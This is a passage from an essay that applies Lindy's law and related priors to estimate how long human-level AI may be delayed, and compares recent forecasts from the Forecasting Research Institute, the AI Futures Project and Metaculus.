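Alexander uses geysers to explain the intuition in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten. Suppose a traveller who knows nothing about geysers passes one. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption within the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence, but if it erupted ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely. He recommends the rule only for processes people don't understand, and thinks a real model of the process is better.

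The same formula also follows from treating research as repeated attempts. *Survival Times and Probabilities* considers an event with a constant but unknown chance of happening in each unit of time, where every value of that chance is equally plausible beforehand. Averaging over these values, with more weight on those that better fit T years of failure, gives T/(T + t). Sevilla and Erdil (2022) derive it in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* by correcting an older rule whose results depended on whether people counted attempts in months or years.

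This second derivation explains why the law has a heavy tail, in which very long waits have a substantial probability. Each year without success is evidence that the problem is hard, so the likely remaining wait grows as time passes. The average wait under this formula is infinite, even though the median is T years.

That makes the wording of the law important. Alexander sometimes states it as a claim about the average, but his percentages match the version about the median. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) works out what happens if the average remaining life of something is proportional to its age. When the average equals the age, the chance of more than t further years becomes the square of the earlier fraction:

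(T ÷ (T + t))²

The chance that a nine-year-old problem stays unsolved for more than fifty more years is 15% under one statement of the law and about 2% under another that sounds almost the same.

### When did the clock start?

The table uses the median version and changes only the starting date.

| Start of the wait | Years by 2026 | Even odds of success by | Chance of more than 50 further years |
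|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 | 2035 | 15% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 2042 | 24% |
| First demonstration that networks forget old tasks, 1989 | 37 | 2063 | 43% |
| AI becomes a field, 1956 | 70 | 2096 | 58% |

A fifty-year delay is either fairly unlikely or more likely than not, depending on the event from which the delay is measured, which is the only difference between the rows.

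Alexander counts from 2017 because he is asking when the next large breakthrough will come, and he dates the last one to that year. That starting point suits this question less well, because the next breakthrough may not supply the missing subsystem. His list of landmarks includes the training methods behind chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, and neither gave AI a lasting memory. The list also has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010.

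For continual learning, 1989 is the more natural starting date, because McCloskey and Cohen identified the problem then. But even that may be too early, because for most of the time since, nobody had a general-purpose system that would have been very useful if it could remember, so few people had a strong reason to solve the problem. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives T = 4 and a 7% chance that a solution takes more than fifty more years.

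The formula also gives implausible results for new problems. One year after someone first attempts a problem, it implies even odds of success within another year, however ambitious the goal. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to fix this by asking what chance of success in the first year would have been reasonable before anyone began. He compared AGI with groups of technologies, such as ambitious but feasible projects that a serious scientific field is trying to complete. He settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

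In effect, Davidson's central assumption adds 300 years to the age of the problem:

P(more than t further years) ≈ (300 + T) ÷ (300 + T + t)

With T = 70, the chance that AGI is more than fifty years away is 370/420, or 88%, far higher than any figure in the table. Davidson's final estimate combined several versions of the rule, some of which counted researchers or compute instead of years. It gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, partly because he allowed some chance that AGI is impossible.

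These figures support a long delay less than they appear to, because Davidson deliberately left out nearly all the evidence. He based his calculation on the amount of time, research and computing that had gone into AI, and on the fact that AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2020, not on what AI systems could do. He meant the result as a starting point for people to adjust, and much new evidence has appeared since.

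Forecasts can also depend heavily on which field AI research is compared to. In 2018 Thinking Complete's *How hard is implementing intelligence?* contrasted the instincts of its author, a computer scientist, with those of a mathematician friend. Mathematicians know many simple questions that stayed open for centuries, while computer scientists work in a field less than a century old, where people can often improve an imperfect solution bit by bit. The essay leaned towards the computer science view, yet its rough forecast implied about a 60% chance that advanced AI was more than fifty years away. The forecast had a heavy tail, with the probability remaining after the first sixty years spread more and more thinly over later dates.

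### A test on machine vision

Suppose someone had applied Lindy's law to machine vision in 1986, twenty years after MIT's summer project. The formula gives even odds of success by 2006, a 25% chance by late 1992 and a 25% chance of a wait beyond 2046. A network matched one practised person's error on ImageNet in 2015, after 29 more years. The chance of a wait at least that long was

20 ÷ (20 + 29) ≈ 41%

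so the actual date fell comfortably within the range. The chance of more than fifty further years was 20/70, or 29%. Forty of those years have passed, and by the stricter standard of adult-level skill on basic visual tasks, machines still hadn't succeeded in January 2026.

Other starting points give worse results. In 1967, when the problem was one year old, the formula gave a 1/49 chance, or 2%, of waiting at least another 48 years. At the beginning of 2012, when the problem was 46 years old, it gave even odds of success by 2058 and only a 6% chance within three years. AlexNet's victory that autumn was much better evidence about the remaining wait than the problem's age.

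Passing the test from 1986 is also weak evidence for the rule. The rule spread half of its probability between 1992 and 2046, so few outcomes would have counted against it.

### Counting effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 contains far more work than a year in 1989. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the related objection that these rules treat attempts as independent, although improving technology should make success more likely over time. One remedy is to measure a problem's age by the effort people have put into it.

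Suppose effort has grown by 10% a year for several decades. Recent years then dominate the total, and all the work ever done on the problem adds up to about 10.5 years of work at today's rate. If effort stays at today's level for the next fifty years, the chance that the problem is still open at the end is

10.5 ÷ (10.5 + 50) ≈ 17%

If effort keeps growing by 10% a year, the total after fifty years will be about 117 times what it is now, so the chance is

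1 ÷ 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 0.9%

Davidson's assumptions about the number of AI researchers fall between these cases. He assumed it would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4% a year afterwards, the average for American research over the previous 80 years. If we count effort that way and assume that it also grew by 11% a year in the past, the chance is about 3%.

The starting date hardly matters now, because most of the work happened recently whether it began in 1956 or 1989. A reader commenting on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* makes a similar point about people interested in when AI will arrive. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling before AI arrives. At 10% annual growth, a doubling takes about seven years, so the median wait is about seven years however old the problem is.

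These results make a long delay look much less likely, but they depend on each unit of effort being as productive as the last. Early researchers usually solve the easier parts, so later ones need more work for each advance. Alexander replies that fields also attract more researchers, so the time between advances usually stays about constant. If he is right, growth in effort normally only offsets the growth in difficulty, and calendar years are a reasonable measure after all. Only unusually fast growth in effort would then shorten the wait. Alexander thinks effort in AI is growing that fast and that AI systems will soon add to it, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound.

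Compute is a poor measure of effort here. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms, grows 10.7-fold a year. By that measure, a problem has only a 1 in 10.7 chance, or 9%, of staying open for one more year, and less than 0.1% for three. Yet lasting memory was still clearly unsolved after the three years to 2026. Extra compute evidently doesn't add a proportional number of new attempts when the missing piece is an idea.

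### Several missing subsystems

Human-level AI has to wait for the slowest subsystem, so the chance of a long delay depends on how many are missing. Suppose there are five, each open for ten years. By Lindy's law, each has a 10/60 chance of taking more than fifty further years. If the five waits are independent, the chance that at least one takes that long is

1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 60%

If they all fall together, it stays at 17%.

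Now suppose instead that each subsystem has the same known chance of being ready in any given year, with an average wait of ten years. The chance that one of them takes more than fifty is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, and for five independent ones it is

1 − (1 − e⁻⁵)⁵ ≈ 3%

| Kind of wait | One subsystem | Five, independent | Five, solved together | Median wait for the last of five independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
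| Lindy's law, T = 10 | 17% | 60% | 17% | 67 years |
| Constant known rate, average of 10 years | 0.7% | 3% | 0.7% | 20 years |

The chance of a fifty-year delay therefore reaches 60% only if the distribution of waiting times has a heavy tail and the gaps are independent. Many independent gaps cause little delay if long waits are rare. Even with a heavy tail, the chance stays at 17% if the gaps are all one underlying obstacle under different names.

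The heavy tail comes from not knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a subsystem is fairly easy, with an average wait of ten years, and a 50% chance that it is hard, with an average wait of a hundred. The chance of more than fifty years is then

0.5 × e⁻⁵ + 0.5 × e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 31%

Nearly all of the risk of a fifty-year delay comes from the hard case. Evidence that the subsystem isn't the hard kind would therefore reduce that risk far more than a small improvement in the expected date would.

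It also casts doubt on the figure of 60%. People are uncertain about all five subsystems for some of the same reasons, such as not knowing whether deep learning can be extended to all of them or how good the next generation of AI researchers will be. If researchers build four of them within ten years, that is a reason to expect the fifth soon. A forecaster who multiplies five separate probabilities without revising any of them ignores this.

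*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps to get 0.4%, estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded. Its figure for sufficient chip production, for example, is 46%, and would be much lower without that assumption. This procedure is correct but hard to carry out honestly. Most people find it difficult to imagine a world in which four unlikely things have already happened, so they tend to give the fifth the probability it would have in the present world.

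Under Lindy's law, the chance of a fifty-year delay seems closer to 17% than to 60%, because the leading candidates for a missing subsystem overlap a good deal. This assumes that ten years is the right age for each candidate.

### Can anyone date basic science?

Some critics of AI forecasting think these calculations are worthless. They argue that AGI requires solving several problems in basic science, including continual learning, generalisation, learning from video and planning tasks made up of many smaller ones, and that nobody can predict when discoveries will come in a science that nobody understands yet. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that extending a trend without a theory of what causes it amounts to believing in magic.

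The trend is also ambiguous, since someone impressed by recent AI can extrapolate to success within a few years, and someone who thinks there has been little progress on the basic problems can just as easily extrapolate to several centuries. These critics conclude that AGI is very unlikely in the next five to ten years, but that nobody can say whether it is 30, 60, 90 or 120 years away.

This is a good argument against precise numbers. The estimates in the table range from 15% to 58% depending on the starting date, and no observation can settle which date to use. But "very unlikely in the next ten years" is also a forecast, and a rather confident one, which conflicts with the claim that the date of a discovery is unknowable. Lindy's law, with 1989 as the starting date, gives a 21% chance that continual learning will be solved within ten years.

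The critics' confidence also depends on the claim that large language models have made no progress on the basic problems. That claim was easier to defend before 2026. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is at least some progress at handling unfamiliar situations, even if the games are simple.

Planners still have to make decisions if they refuse to give a number. An education ministry that assumes people will do most intellectual work in 2070 is acting on a probability, even if nobody writes it down.

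### The slow cases are easier to remember

The record of past delays is a less reliable guide because people don't remember every case equally well. Suppose researchers listed 100 missing capacities, of which 90 arrived within ten years and 10 took fifty. If people remember all 10 slow cases but only 9 of the 90 quick ones, they will conclude that about half of all missing capacities take fifty years, when the true share is 10%.

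The board game Go is one example of progress that came sooner than people expected. In 1997, after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take about ten more years. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. People had been writing Go programs since the 1960s, so a forecast based on Lindy's law would have been even further off than Coulom's.

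AI also reached a milestone in mathematics earlier than forecasters expected. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent record at predicting world events) expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both groups had also underestimated progress on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuaLITY (reading comprehension).

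Go and mathematics are formal tasks whose answers a computer can check, so they may not be representative either. Forecasters have been too optimistic about machines that act in the physical world, as Musk was about driverless Teslas. A missing memory subsystem falls somewhere between these cases, because a computer can check whether a system recalls a fact but can't easily check whether six months in a job have improved its judgment.

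Counting only solved problems also creates a bias, because it leaves out the open ones, which include some of the longest waits. Household robots, for example, should be counted as a delay that hasn't ended. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of every capacity that experts once called missing, with the date each one arrived, if it has. Without such a list, any figure for the share of missing capacities that take fifty years is a guess.

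### What forecasters expect

Several groups forecast when advanced AI will arrive, but they define arrival differently. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute sets a demanding standard for AGI, which requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

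In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Including the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, the experts' chance of AGI by 2065 is roughly

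0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The panel's answers imply a chance of roughly 60% to 80% that AGI arrives by 2076, and so roughly a 20% to 40% chance that it is more than fifty years away. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

The panel's probability is the highest among the main current forecasts, but it covers delays caused by regulation, war, high costs or several missing components, as well as by one missing subsystem. The panel was also forecasting what its own members will say, which may lag behind what AI can do. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* criticised how the institute had presented an earlier question of this type, and the institute revised its report.

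The panel may also underestimate the pace of progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

The AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, forecasts a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group extrapolates from three trends: how much AI speeds up programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of the tasks AI can complete. In August 2026 the group decided that its future forecasts would assume everything goes as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes delays caused by governments. It had not been clear about this before.

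Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August the group's dates had moved slightly earlier again.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, users predict when developers will announce the first general AI system (Anthony 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*). According to a copy of the question on another site, Manifold (*When will the first general AI system be devised*), it must be a single system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as an AI. The median forecast on Metaculus was June 2033 in late 2025. By late July 2026 it had moved to October 2032, according to Metaculus's list of questions on AGI.

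| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Median | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | AGI arrives before 2100, an 80% chance | 2050 | 25% after 2065 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Not clearly stated | Mid-2028, as of April 2026 | – |
| AI Futures Project, Halstead | Automated Coder | As fast as technically feasible | Before 2030 | 20% after January 2035 |
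| Anthony, Metaculus | One system passes a set of tests | None | October 2032 | 25% after June 2045, as of late 2025 |

Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from how they define human-level AI. A system with frozen weights and a large context window could hold a two-hour conversation without any lasting memory, and it might replace programmers if good notes are enough for software work. But it would probably need to learn each job over months to outperform strong professionals in every office job. The forecast whose definition most clearly requires the missing subsystem also has the latest median.

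The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus both leave each forecaster to decide how much to allow for unknown gaps. In an older copy of Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, forecasters gave a 2.3% probability to dates after 2199.

Members of the AI Futures Project adjust their model's results by hand. In an earlier forecast, Eli Lifland set his median for a similar milestone at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he thought the model might be missing something. He now thinks 2030 was the better estimate, and he still forecasts later dates than the model does, though by a smaller margin. Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too high, so he lowered them to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns.

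Halstead's figures happen to lie close to a Lindy curve with T of about 2.2 years. If the curve continued in the same way, the chance of waiting more than fifty years for an Automated Coder would be

2.2 ÷ (2.2 + 50) ≈ 4%

Halstead made no such claim, and two points can't establish the shape of a tail. The AI Futures Project expects later dates to be more spread out because compute and the number of human researchers will grow more slowly. If the missing subsystem isn't ready before that growth slows, each further year will increase the total effort by a smaller percentage than a year does now.

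All these forecasts change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all had shortened their estimates in recent years and none was especially reliable. A median that moves by more than a year within a few months is weak evidence about what will happen by 2076.
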